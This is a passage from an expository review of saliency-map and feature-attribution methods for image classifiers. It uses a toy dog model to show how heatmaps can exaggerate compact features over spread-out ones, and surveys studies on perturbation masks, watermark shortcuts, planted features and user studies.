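A colour scale that starts at the lowest score removes most of this common offset, but random errors remain, though they shrink as the number of masks grows. With 4,000 masks, as in the original VGG16 settings, each toy score has a standard error of about 0.03. That is small compared with the snout's lead of 0.5 over an empty cell, but it is half of the fur's lead of 0.06. A faint, spread-out feature is therefore much harder to distinguish from noise than a compact one.

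Even a compact feature can look unimportant if other classes share it. In one of Sakowicz's examples, an exception to the usual pattern, the map for a photograph of a bull mastiff was darkest around the eyes and snout when a high share of cells was visible. Sakowicz attributes this to softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The eyes and snout also raised the probabilities of "Shih-Tzu" and "pug", which left less for "bull mastiff".

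*Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2021) introduced D-RISE, which applies random masking to object detectors. D-RISE weights each mask by how closely the detections in the masked image resemble the original detection. The map is still a weighted sum of masks, so we expect the same dimming of large features.

### A price for every deleted pixel

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimisation program choose the shape of the hidden region. A mask assigns each pixel a value between 1 (kept) and 0 (deleted). In what they call the deletion game, the program looks for the mask that minimises

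λ × (number of deleted pixels) + class score of the altered image

The weight λ acts as a price per deleted pixel. Without it, the program could simply delete the whole image.

If λ is 0.001 in the toy model, deleting the snout adds a penalty of 400 × 0.001 = 0.4 and lowers the score by 1, a net gain of 0.6. Deleting the fur adds a penalty of 10 and lowers the score by only 3, a net loss of 7. Deleting part of the fur also gives a net loss, because each pixel adds 0.001 to the penalty and lowers the score by only 0.0003. The best mask therefore deletes the snout and keeps the fur, although removing the fur would lower the score three times as much. The same is true for any λ between 0.0003 and 0.0025. For a linear model, the best mask deletes every pixel whose attribution exceeds λ, so it is a gradient heatmap with a threshold.

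The penalty for deleting cells was low in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments. Their mask had 28 × 28 cells and the default λ was 0.0001, so deleting all 784 cells would have added only 0.078 to the quantity they minimised. But that quantity also included the probability of the class, which can't fall below zero. Once deleting a small region has brought the probability close to zero, deleting more can barely lower it. If deleting either the face or the coat would be enough, even a tiny penalty makes the smaller region the better solution.

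This may have happened with their photograph of a Pekinese dog, where the mask covered only the face. Fong and Vedaldi present such masks as evidence that sometimes only part of an object is essential. The mask shows that the network failed to recognise the dog without its face, but not whether it would have recognised the dog without its coat.

Fong and Vedaldi designed their method to find small regions. They tested it by drawing boxes around the highlighted areas of several kinds of heatmap and blurring the contents. On average, the boxes needed to suppress the class probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% were smallest for their own masks.

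However, the preference for small regions has a lower limit. Without further constraints, the program sometimes found patterns that fooled the network instead of deleting the object. In a picture of a maypole, it left the pole intact and drew artefacts in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a penalty for ragged masks, but noticed that the method then failed to highlight very small objects. The penalty also worked against scattered evidence. In the supplementary materials to their 2019 paper, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi compared methods and found that the 2017 masks consistently formed one connected region, even when the image contained several objects of the same class.

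### Eyes and feet

Fong and Vedaldi had the impression that their masks favoured animals' faces over appendages such as feet, and they tested this on 3,558 images from 76 animal classes. In each image, people had marked at least one eye and one foot. Fong and Vedaldi averaged the mask values in a 5 × 5 pixel window around each marked point. In all 76 classes, the average value was lower at the eyes than at the feet, so the masks deleted more at the eyes.

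The difference varied by animal. According to Fong and Vedaldi's supplementary materials, the average value at the feet was 3.70 times the value at the eyes for dogs and 4.03 times for small mammals, but only 1.96 times for amphibians and reptiles. The ratio was 3.82 for tigers and 1.07 for bison.

This result compares two compact features and is not evidence about small versus large ones. The windows were equally large, so the study measured the density of deletion at two points. It did not compare either point with the animal's fur or body. The masks were also too coarse to isolate an eye, because each cell covered about 8 × 8 pixels and the program blurred the enlarged mask. The value at the eye therefore partly reflects the rest of the face.

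Eyes and feet differ in more than size. Feet may be less informative about the species, and grass or water may hide part of them. Their position may also matter, because the optimisation usually started from a circular mask at the centre of the image, and feet are often near the bottom. A test of size would have to give the network the same amount of evidence in a small area and in a large one.

### A fixed area instead of a price

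No value of λ is obviously right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that a mask's score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so masks made with different weights can't be compared. They fix the area instead. For areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, their program searches for the region of that size that gives the highest class score when it stays sharp and everything else is blurred.

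In the toy model, with black in place of blur, the best region always starts with the snout and then takes in as much fur as the area allows:

| Area kept | Snout pixels | Fur pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 400 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 400 | 2,109 | 1.63 |
| 10% | 400 | 4,618 | 2.39 |
| 20% | 400 | 9,635 | 3.89 |
| 40% | 400 | 10,000 | 4.00 |

Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, reads such a series as a ranking of regions that also measures how important each one is. In the toy example, the snout ranks first because it adds more to the score per pixel, but its 400 pixels add only 1 point in total, while the fur's 10,000 add 3. A reader can work out the fur's contribution by following the score as the mask grows, but not from the smallest mask alone, which leaves the fur out.

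Combining the masks into one heatmap loses part of this information. For one test, Fong and colleagues added up the masks for 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image. The toy snout appears in all four masks and an average fur pixel in 1.7, so the snout is 2.3 times as bright in the sum. They then smoothed the sum with a wide blur. In the toy model, this would make the snout dimmer than the fur, because the blur spreads the small snout over its surroundings.

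On photographs, Fong and colleagues found with VGG16 that a distinctive part, such as a dog's nose, was usually enough for a high score. The area needed to match the full image's score varied widely. In their supplementary examples, it was 5% of the image for a mousetrap, 10% for a Newfoundland dog and 80% for one vulture. Up to that area, larger masks gave higher scores in 98.45% of the images tested, so in most cases the networks did accumulate evidence as more of the image became visible.

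If the network still recognises the animal when only the nose is left sharp, it doesn't need sharp fur while the nose is visible. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the snout than a bright patch in a gradient map. But blurring removes the fur's texture and leaves much of its colour, so the network may still be using the coat. The search also stops at the smallest region that works, so it doesn't show whether the fur without the nose would work too.

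The result can also depend on whether the method searches for a region to keep or a region to delete. Fong describes two terms from related work: the smallest sufficient region is the smallest one that allows a correct prediction by itself, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest one whose removal prevents a correct prediction. Suppose the toy classifier outputs "dog" whenever the score is at least 3.1. Deleting 361 snout pixels brings the score below this threshold, so the smallest destroying region lies entirely in the snout. The smallest sufficient region has 7,400 pixels, 7,000 of them fur.

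## What besides size makes small features look brighter?

Every pixel in the toy model has the value 1, so the snout and the fur differ only in size. In a photograph, the snout may also be lighter or darker than the coat and have sharper edges. Software then converts the attributions into colours, and a person interprets the result. The contrast, the colour conversion and the person's interpretation can each make the snout stand out more or less than the toy model's ratio of 8.3, even if the model's reliance on the snout doesn't change.

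### Contrast

Many methods multiply a pixel's gradient by its value or by its difference from the baseline. If the toy dog has a white snout with the value 1 and dark fur with the value 0.2, the score becomes 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The gradients stay the same, but multiplying them by the pixel values makes each snout pixel 42 times as bright in the heatmap as each fur pixel.

We can reverse the number scale, so that 0 stands for white and 1 for black, and adjust the formula so that every picture keeps its score. The dog looks the same, but its snout pixels now have the value 0 and its fur pixels 0.8. The snout disappears from the heatmap and only the fur remains.

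| Size of the attribution, ignoring its sign | Snout pixel | Fur pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, either scale | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| Gradient times value, black = 0 | 0.0025 | 0.00006 |
| Gradient times value, white = 0 | 0 | 0.00024 |

Both maps obey completeness. The first divides up the 1.6-point difference in score between this picture and a black one. The second divides up the −2.4-point difference between this picture and a white one, to which a white snout contributes nothing.

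Multiplying the gradients by the image tends to make maps look sharper. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced a method that averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, points out that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none.

Multiplying by pixel values favours bright structures of any size. With a black baseline, it would make a black nose in a white coat dimmer in the heatmap, the reverse of the usual snout-fur pattern. Edges favour small features more consistently, because a small shape has more outline for its area. In the toy image, 19% of the snout's pixels lie on its border, compared with 4% of the fur's, so a map that responded only to outlines would give the snout almost five times as much heat per pixel. Real fur also has edges between its hairs, which would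 reduce or reverse the difference.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how strongly such image properties affect the maps of trained networks. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 × 128 pixels, and designed a pale, translucent watermark consisting of a logo and some text. Its 1,983 pixels cover 12% of a picture. They then trained convolutional networks in three settings:

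| Training setting | Dogs with a watermark | Cats with a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% |

The watermark helps to tell dogs from cats only in the confounded setting, and the networks trained in that setting learned to use it. On new pictures with the same 80/20 split, they had a 92% chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. This fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The balanced networks scored about 89% on both sets.

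Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test picture, with and without the watermark, and computed heatmaps with five methods. Three were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and Deconvolution (which passes only positive signals back through the network). The other two, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, were variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. LRP-ε adds a small stabilising term to the basic rule, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

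Their measure of relative importance is

average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area ÷ average attribution per pixel in the whole picture

where all attributions count as positive. A value of 1 means that the area is no brighter than the picture as a whole. (The toy snout would score 31 and the toy fur 3.8.) For integrated gradients, the averages for cat and dog pictures were:

| Source of the map | Test pictures with the watermark | Same pictures without it |
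|---|---|---|
| Confounded networks | 1.8 to 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Balanced networks | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Networks that never saw a watermark in training | 2.3 to 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.1 |

Across all five methods, the averages ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 with the watermark and were often close to 2. Without it, they ranged from 1.0 to 1.2. The edge filter in the last row uses no network and only compares each pixel with its four neighbours, yet it produced much the same pattern.

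Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 42% to 72%, depending on the method and the training settings compared. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training (confounded or balanced) explained 2% to 3%. Training explained up to 33% in comparisons that included the networks trained without watermarks. But the watermark received the most credit in those networks, even though they could not have learned anything from it.

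Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous image structure affects these maps far more than what the network has learned does. Their support for this comes from the two settings where the watermark was useless for telling the classes apart. The large gap in the confounded networks isn't evidence against the maps, because we would expect a faithful map of a watermark detector to highlight the watermark when it is present and show little when it is absent.

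A useless feature can still affect the output. The networks trained without watermarks scored 90% on clean pictures and 87% when half the pictures in each class had a watermark. The unfamiliar watermark evidently changed their class scores, so a heatmap should give it some credit. In the balanced setting, a network may also use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark's effect from the animal behind it, a possibility Clark and colleagues call suppression. The study doesn't report how removing the watermark changes the output, so we can't tell how much credit would have been right.

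The small difference between confounded and balanced networks is harder to dismiss. When the watermark stopped predicting the class, the confounded networks lost 13 percentage points of accuracy and the balanced ones lost almost none. Yet their average relative importance under integrated gradients differed by less than 0.2, so a viewer could hardly tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it.

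In Google PAIR's watermark demonstration, however, the strongest pixels in the maps moved into the watermark's area as the share of watermarked cats in training rose from 0% to 100%. The 100% model's maps generally highlighted that corner even in pictures without a watermark, though less clearly. Google PAIR used squared gradients without multiplying them by pixel values, a method that Clark and colleagues did not test, and its shortcut was stronger than an 80/20 split. So the conclusion that training hardly matters may not extend to plain gradients or to models that rely almost entirely on one cue.

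**Reversing the colours.** The watermark was both bright and sharp-edged. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures with the number scale reversed, as in the toy example above. The networks performed about as well as before, and the edge filter gives the same result on either scale. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks and no visible shift for the third group. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the area's relative importance.

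The watermark's edges had not changed, so for the methods whose results reversed, much of its prominence must have come from its pixel values and the choice of zero as the reference. LRP-ε fits this explanation well because on many networks it nearly equals gradient times input. Deconvolution does not multiply by pixel values, so its unchanged result suggests that it responds to edges. It is less clear why LRP-αβ behaved like Deconvolution rather than LRP-ε.

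**Lightness of the whole image.** A second study by Clark and colleagues examined lightness across the whole image, a property with no specific location. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, so lightness had its own input channel. In the confounded setting, they darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the baseline setting, all pictures had the same distribution of lightness.

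The confounded networks relied heavily on lightness. Their score fell from 97% to 64% when lightness no longer predicted the class. If the maps had reflected this reliance, both darkening and lightening should have raised the credit for the lightness channel, since each was a clue to the class. Only Deconvolution showed this pattern, and only weakly. In all three settings, the other four methods assigned the channel more credit in lighter pictures and less in darker ones. Training had some influence, because the gap in credit between light and dark pictures was wider in the confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ.

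Both studies used small convolutional networks of one standard type, and neither varied the size of a feature. The watermark covered the same 1,983 pixels in every comparison, and the lightness changes covered the whole picture. The results therefore show that contrast can make an area bright even when size does not change, but not how much of a real snout's brightness comes from contrast and how much from size. Separating the two would require varying a feature's area and contrast independently while keeping its effect on the network constant.

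### Display

The simplest colour scale gives the largest attribution full brightness and scales the others in proportion. The toy snout then has a brightness of 100% and the fur 12%. This scale is sensitive to outliers. If one snout pixel had ten times the attribution of the other snout pixels, the rest of the snout would drop to 10% and the fur to 1.2%.

*SmoothGrad* recommends clipping outliers, which means lowering every value above the 99th percentile to the value at that percentile. It reports that maps may otherwise be almost entirely black. In the toy image, the top 1% is about 502 pixels, but the snout has only 400, so the 99th percentile is the value of a fur pixel. Clipping therefore makes the snout and the fur equally bright.

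This result depends on the snout's exact size. A snout 22 pixels wide covers slightly less than 1% of the image, and clipping makes it as bright as the fur. At 23 pixels it covers slightly more than 1%, so the clipping limit falls on a snout pixel instead, and the fur has only 16% of the snout's brightness. When clipping makes the two equally bright, it can make the fur look too important. Fur then makes up 96% of the bright area but supplies 75% of the score.

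Other programs apply a threshold and show only the strongest pixels. The top 1% of pixels in the toy image includes all 400 snout pixels but only about 102 of the 10,000 fur pixels. Google PAIR kept only the top 0.5% when it measured how many strong pixels lay in the watermark's area, because most gradient values were very close to zero. In the toy image, this would leave 251 pixels, all in the snout, so counting strong pixels would place 100% of the evidence there, although the snout supplies only 25% of the score.

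Squaring the gradients, which Google PAIR did to reduce noise, widens the gap between snout and fur before the heatmap is displayed. A ratio of 8.3 becomes 69, and the fur's brightness falls to 1.4%, or about 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, which would look black to most readers.

| Display of the toy heatmap | Snout | Fur |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled to the maximum | 100% brightness | 12% brightness |
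| Squared, then scaled to the maximum | 100% brightness | 1.4% brightness |
| Top 0.5% of pixels | 251 of 400 pixels | None |
| Top 1% of pixels | All 400 pixels | About 102 of 10,000 pixels |
| Clipped at the 99th percentile | 100% brightness | 100% brightness |

All five displays come from the same attributions, so a published heatmap is hard to interpret if its caption doesn't state the scale, the threshold and any clipping.

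Gradient maps tend to break up large areas. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) discusses a possible reason, which is that gradients can change abruptly from place to place. So in a real photograph, the fur pixels that survive a threshold would probably be scattered specks that look like noise, while an equally uneven snout might still form a recognisable cluster.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) measured how such choices affect people's judgements. Their 90 participants saw Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold. In each trial, participants saw nine versions of one map with different settings and selected every version that faithfully captured an outlined object. For heatmaps, the most influential setting was the lower limit, below which all values get the darkest colour. In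 the toy map, any lower limit above 12% of the maximum would hide the fur completely.

Participants were more tolerant of maps that extended beyond the object, accepting 3.6 of the nine versions on average, than of maps that covered only part of it, where they accepted 2.4. For maps that extended beyond the object, the average was 3.9 with heatmaps and 4.2 with contours, but only 2.6 with masks. Zhao and colleagues infer that people discount the weaker areas of a heatmap by using its gradations, which a mask removes.

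These results concern how well a map matches an object's outline. Someone might reject a map that shows only the snout for leaving out most of the dog, even if the network used only the snout. The experiment doesn't show whether people who see a bright snout and dim fur would conclude that the snout mattered more in total.

### Readers

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect in at least one respect (a study could report several outcomes). In one study, people could use the maps more easily when a single, localised object defined the class than when the class depended on properties of the whole scene. In another, on choosing chess moves, people tended to miss important features that the map did not highlight.

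A 2018 experiment, also in Müller's review, comes closer to the snout-fur problem because it compared a small feature with a large one. The researchers wanted to compare heatmaps with concept vectors, which measure a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "striped". They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. The caption always named the right class for one network and was random for another. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether they relied on the picture or the caption. Performance stayed high for cabs, so the networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise them.

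Fifty people then looked at four pictures at a time with their heatmaps, made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a ten-point scale. They correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, the error went in the direction we would expect from the snout-fur problem. People rated the caption as more important than the picture when the captions had always been correct in training, and saw no clear difference when the captions had been random.

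Size may have contributed to this error, but printed words also have sharp edges and strong contrast, and people may look at text first for reasons unrelated to the heatmap. The overall result of 52% also indicates that the maps were uninformative, not that people consistently favoured the compact feature. The two heatmap methods never both conveyed the right answer.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that heatmaps led people to name parts such as legs more often and colour or background less often, and it measured the size of this shift. Its 64 participants, who had a technical background, studied 12 example pictures at a time and predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new one. Half saw LRP-αβ heatmaps next to the examples. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to.

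With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones that a map could highlight on or near the animal, compared with 54.6% without heatmaps. However, the study counted fur, skin and coat pattern among these features, so its main result doesn't show whether heatmaps shift attention from fur to snouts.

People who saw the heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly in 60.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for those who did not.

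More recent studies have mostly addressed other questions. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps in three colour scales to 455 people, who judged whether a network's prediction was correct. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, although their average confidence was 73%, and the colour scale made no significant difference to accuracy. People with visual impairments were less confident than others and reported more effort, and the size of both gaps depended on the colour scale. With accuracy so close to guessing, the study was unlikely to detect a benefit from better colours. It also did not test whether a colour scale changes how important a dim area looks next to a bright one.

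The user study in *MorphoSHAP* (2026) shows how an evaluation can itself favour compact features. Participants tried to name an object from the region that a method highlighted. To compare the paper's own method fairly with others, the study kept the highlighted region the same size for every method. For methods that score pixels, it highlighted the highest-scoring ones. If that size were 400 pixels, a pixel heatmap of the toy dog would reveal the snout and no fur.

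In a second task, participants picked the clearest and most accurate explanation, with instructions to prefer highlighted regions that identified relevant pixels "without being so broad that they became uninformative". This advice is sensible if the network used a small part of the picture, but it could count against an accurate map if the network used the whole coat or the background.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which of two objects in a picture a heatmap pointed to. This tests whether a map picks out the right object, but not whether it ranks that object's features correctly. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether gradient maps contained enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Maps with the snout-fur error could still get high ratings,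 because a clean, bright snout may look like enough reason to call something a dog.

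## Do heatmaps reveal a spread-out feature when the model is known to rely on it?

To judge whether a heatmap has left out something important, we need to know what the network relies on. Researchers can arrange this by adding a feature, such as a stamp or a blurred background, to the training pictures of one class. They check that the trained network uses the feature, then see whether heatmaps highlight it. The main experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023. Few focused mainly on the feature's size. Most were designed to test whether heatmaps can expose shortcuts, which are clues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task.

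### One background found, another missed

Heatmaps did fairly well in an early test with a very large feature, the image background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) placed birds on photographs of sky and dogs on photographs of bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When shown sky or bamboo without any animals, the network still chose the class paired with that background 97% of the time, so it could decide from the background alone.

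They compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map, in which the whole background is bright and the animal is black. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images window by window. Identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

Two years later, a team that included three of the same researchers got a different result for another background. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, each to one class only. The tag, for example, appeared on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

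To confirm that a network relied on the feature, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the feature's class. They required more than 85% to switch. In the normal networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched for each of the three features.

The two studies have four heatmap methods in common. One of them, guided backpropagation, is a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network. The table shows the SSIM scores for the pictures of dogs, or of dogs and birds in the case of sky and bamboo:

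| Method | Sky or bamboo background | Blurred background | Tag | Tag, in networks that ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, similarity scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.31 for the blur. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They report similar results for the stripes and the tag.

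The sky and bamboo scored roughly twice as high as the blur, even though the blur also covered everything except the animal. The two studies used different networks and photographs, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the kind of evidence, as well as its area, affects whether a heatmap finds a feature.

The 2022 paper's figures for blur are inconsistent. Its first table gives scores of 0.13 to 0.21 for similarity to the true region, but a second table, for the hand X-rays, gives 0.49 to 0.92. The paper's conclusions match the low figures, which may well be right, but the conflict makes it uncertain how badly the maps failed.

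### How far to trust these scores

The last column of the table weakens the good result for the tag. On pictures with a tag, the plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). On X-rays, the maps did score higher for networks that relied on the tag, for example 0.65 against 0.56 for plain gradients on hands. Still, a viewer who saw a bright tag could not safely infer that the network used it, a problem that also appeared in the 2026 watermark study.

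SSIM itself may favour small features, because it treats two black areas as identical and the ideal map for a tag is almost entirely black. A completely black heatmap shows nothing, but it scores about 0.98 if the tag fills 2% of the picture, compared with about 0.3 if a background fills 70%. Real heatmaps benefit less, because even faint noise in a dark area lowers the score sharply. The area of the ideal map could still explain some of the gap between tag and blur, but it could explain the gap between the two backgrounds only if the animals differed greatly in size.

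The 2022 study also compared the maps from networks that relied on a tag or blur with maps from normal networks. For dogs with a tag, the maps from networks that relied on the tag resembled the ideal map (0.71 to 0.88) more than the normal networks' maps (0.59 to 0.73). But the maps from networks that relied on blur resembled the normal networks' maps (0.47 to 0.73) more than the ideal map (0.29 to 0.35).

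SSIM also penalises a region for being dim. In the toy heatmap the fur has 12% of the snout's brightness, so its interior would score only 0.24 against an ideal map that shows the fur in white. Squaring the gradients first would lower the score to 0.03. This probably explains why SmoothGrad-Squared (0.06) and VarGrad (0.08) scored far below the other 13 methods on sky and bamboo. The first squares its values, and the second computes a variance, which also involves squaring.

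Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with a second, more lenient ideal, in which the brightness of the background followed the heatmap of the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad, which had nearly failed the first comparison, scored highest. These scores show that adding an animal changed the map of the background little, but not that the map covered the background. A heatmap with only a few bright bamboo stalks could score well if the same stalks were bright with and without the animal.

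The ideal map for the sky and bamboo pictures is also somewhat uncertain. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on these data and found that it reached high accuracy on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. The network might therefore use the animal too, in which case a map that highlighted the animal would not be wrong. They also point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still contains the dog's outline, so a heatmap that is bright everywhere except on the dog could come from a network that recognises the outline.

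The maps gave people limited help in either case. In the 2020 study, 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a classifier that relied on the background, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal one. In the 2022 study, which had 200 participants, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without any explanation. It was no lower when the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts.

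### The share of credit in large regions

Zhou and colleagues designed their own experiment so that a network could not succeed without the planted feature. They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, 1,200 per species, and assigned the labels at random, so that the birds themselves no longer predicted anything. Then they altered the pictures with one of the two labels in one of five ways:

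| Alteration | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Blur | Everywhere outside a central circle |
| Darkening | Inside a central circle |
| Shift in hue | A vertical stripe |
| Random pixel noise | A vertical stripe |
| Watermark | A random position inside a fixed rectangle |

A network that ignored the alteration would be right only half the time on average. Of 100 networks, 70 classified more than 95% of new pictures correctly, so those 70 must have relied almost entirely on the altered region.

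The measure was the share of all attribution, ignoring sign, that fell inside this region. For the watermark, the region was the whole rectangle, because a network can also learn from the absence of a watermark anywhere in it. An accurate map should put nearly 100% of the attribution inside the region, whatever its size, whereas a random map would put 40% in a region that covers 40% of the picture.

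None of the five methods (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP) came consistently close to 100%. Gradient SHAP did best. On average, it placed 69% of the heatmap's brightness in regions that covered 40% of the picture, so these regions were about 3.3 times as bright per pixel as the rest of the picture, which the network hardly used. The results also depended strongly on the type of alteration.

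Zhou and colleagues plotted the share against the size of the region because the share naturally grows with size. A rough calculation shows why a growing share need not mean a more useful map. Suppose the planted feature always gets the same total credit and noise spreads evenly over the whole picture. To match the figures for Gradient SHAP, the noise must add up to 1.07 times the feature's credit. If we keep both amounts fixed and change only the area, we get:

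| Share of the picture that the feature covers | Share of the credit inside it | Brightness per pixel, relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 48 times |
| 20% | 59% | 5.7 times |
| 40% | 69% | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 90% | 2.2 times |

The largest feature receives the largest share of the credit, but its brightness, which is what a reader sees, makes it the hardest to make out. These figures are not measurements, and noise in real maps is uneven, but they show that an experiment can give large features a higher score even as they become harder to see.

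In a further 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues let the birds keep some of their predictive value. If each picture keeps its original label with probability r, the altered region's Shapley value should be at least 1.5 − r of the total for a nearly perfect network. This minimum falls from 100% when the labels are random (r = 0.5) to 50% when they are all correct (r = 1). Gradient SHAP is meant to estimate Shapley values. With the watermark, it clearly gave the region less credit as the birds became more informative, but it showed no such trend with the other alterations.

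### Squares of three sizes

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) varied the size of a planted feature in *What Do You See?*. They trained networks to assign any picture with a grey square to one particular class. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, and was either always in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The smallest square has 400 pixels, the same as the toy snout, and the largest has 3,600. For the evaluation, they used pictures in which adding the square had changed the network's prediction, so they knew that the square affected the output.

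A program detected edges in each heatmap and drew a box around them. The researchers then measured two things. The overlap is the area that the box shares with the true square, divided by the area that the two cover together. The recovery rate is the share of pictures that return to the correct class when the original pixels replace everything inside the box. For plain gradients, the results for the three sizes were:

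| Network and position | Overlap at 20, 40 and 60 pixels | Recovery rate at 20, 40 and 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, corner | 0.54, 0.32, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.45, 0.24 |
| VGG16, random | 0.53, 0.46, 0.47 | 0.92, 0.89, 0.84 |
| ResNet-50, corner | 0.26, 0.20, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.79, 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, random | 0.27, 0.40, 0.49 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.71 |
| AlexNet, corner | 0.60, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.98, 0.73, 0.71 |
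| AlexNet, random | 0.57, 0.67, 0.74 | 0.88, 0.94, 0.98 |

Larger squares were harder to find in three of the six cases and easier in the other three. In VGG16, the heatmaps highlighted the larger squares only around their edges. This is consistent with a detector that responds to outlines, whose evidence grows with perimeter rather than area, but not every network showed this pattern.

Perturbation methods had more trouble with large squares, though not always. When the position was random, the overlap for occlusion fell from 0.37 to 0.10 in VGG16, from 0.68 to 0.11 in ResNet-50 and from 0.36 to 0.23 in AlexNet as the square grew from 20 to 60 pixels. When the square was in the corner, the overlap at 60 pixels was about as high as at 20 or higher. This counts against redundancy as the explanation, since a patch may hide only part of a large square in either position. Lin and colleagues attribute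 the general weakness at random positions to the patch moving in fixed steps.

LIME's recovery rate was lower for the largest square than for the smallest in all six cases. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 at 20 pixels and from 0.60 to 0.81 at 60 pixels. Part of the reason is that whatever remains of a large square outside the box may still be enough to trigger the wrong class.

Lin and colleagues conclude that heatmap methods are not effective at detecting large triggers, based on a third measure, the number of pixels that still differ from the original picture after the repair. But this number tends to grow with the size of the square even if the map is equally good. A box that misses a tenth of the square leaves 40 pixels unrepaired at the smallest size and 360 at the largest. The overlap and the recovery rate support the weaker conclusion that size can make a feature harder to find, depending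 on the network and the method.

These results are consistent with the toy model's arithmetic, because each picture contained only one planted feature. The toy fur looks dim because the snout sets the top of the colour scale. Without the snout, the same fur would appear at full brightness and get 100% of the credit. A method could therefore pass every test with a single planted feature and still mislead people about a dog with both a snout and fur.

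### Backgrounds and leaf veins

The user study *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* measured how much heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's output. Participants looked at five pictures with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without heatmaps. They did this three times. The utility score divides their accuracy by that of people who had studied the same examples without heatmaps, so 1.10 means 10% more accurate. About 240 people took part in each task. Plain gradient maps did poorly on a background task and well on leaves.

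In one task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves and seemed to use the background, such as snow or grass. In the other, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves and seemed to use the veins or margins.
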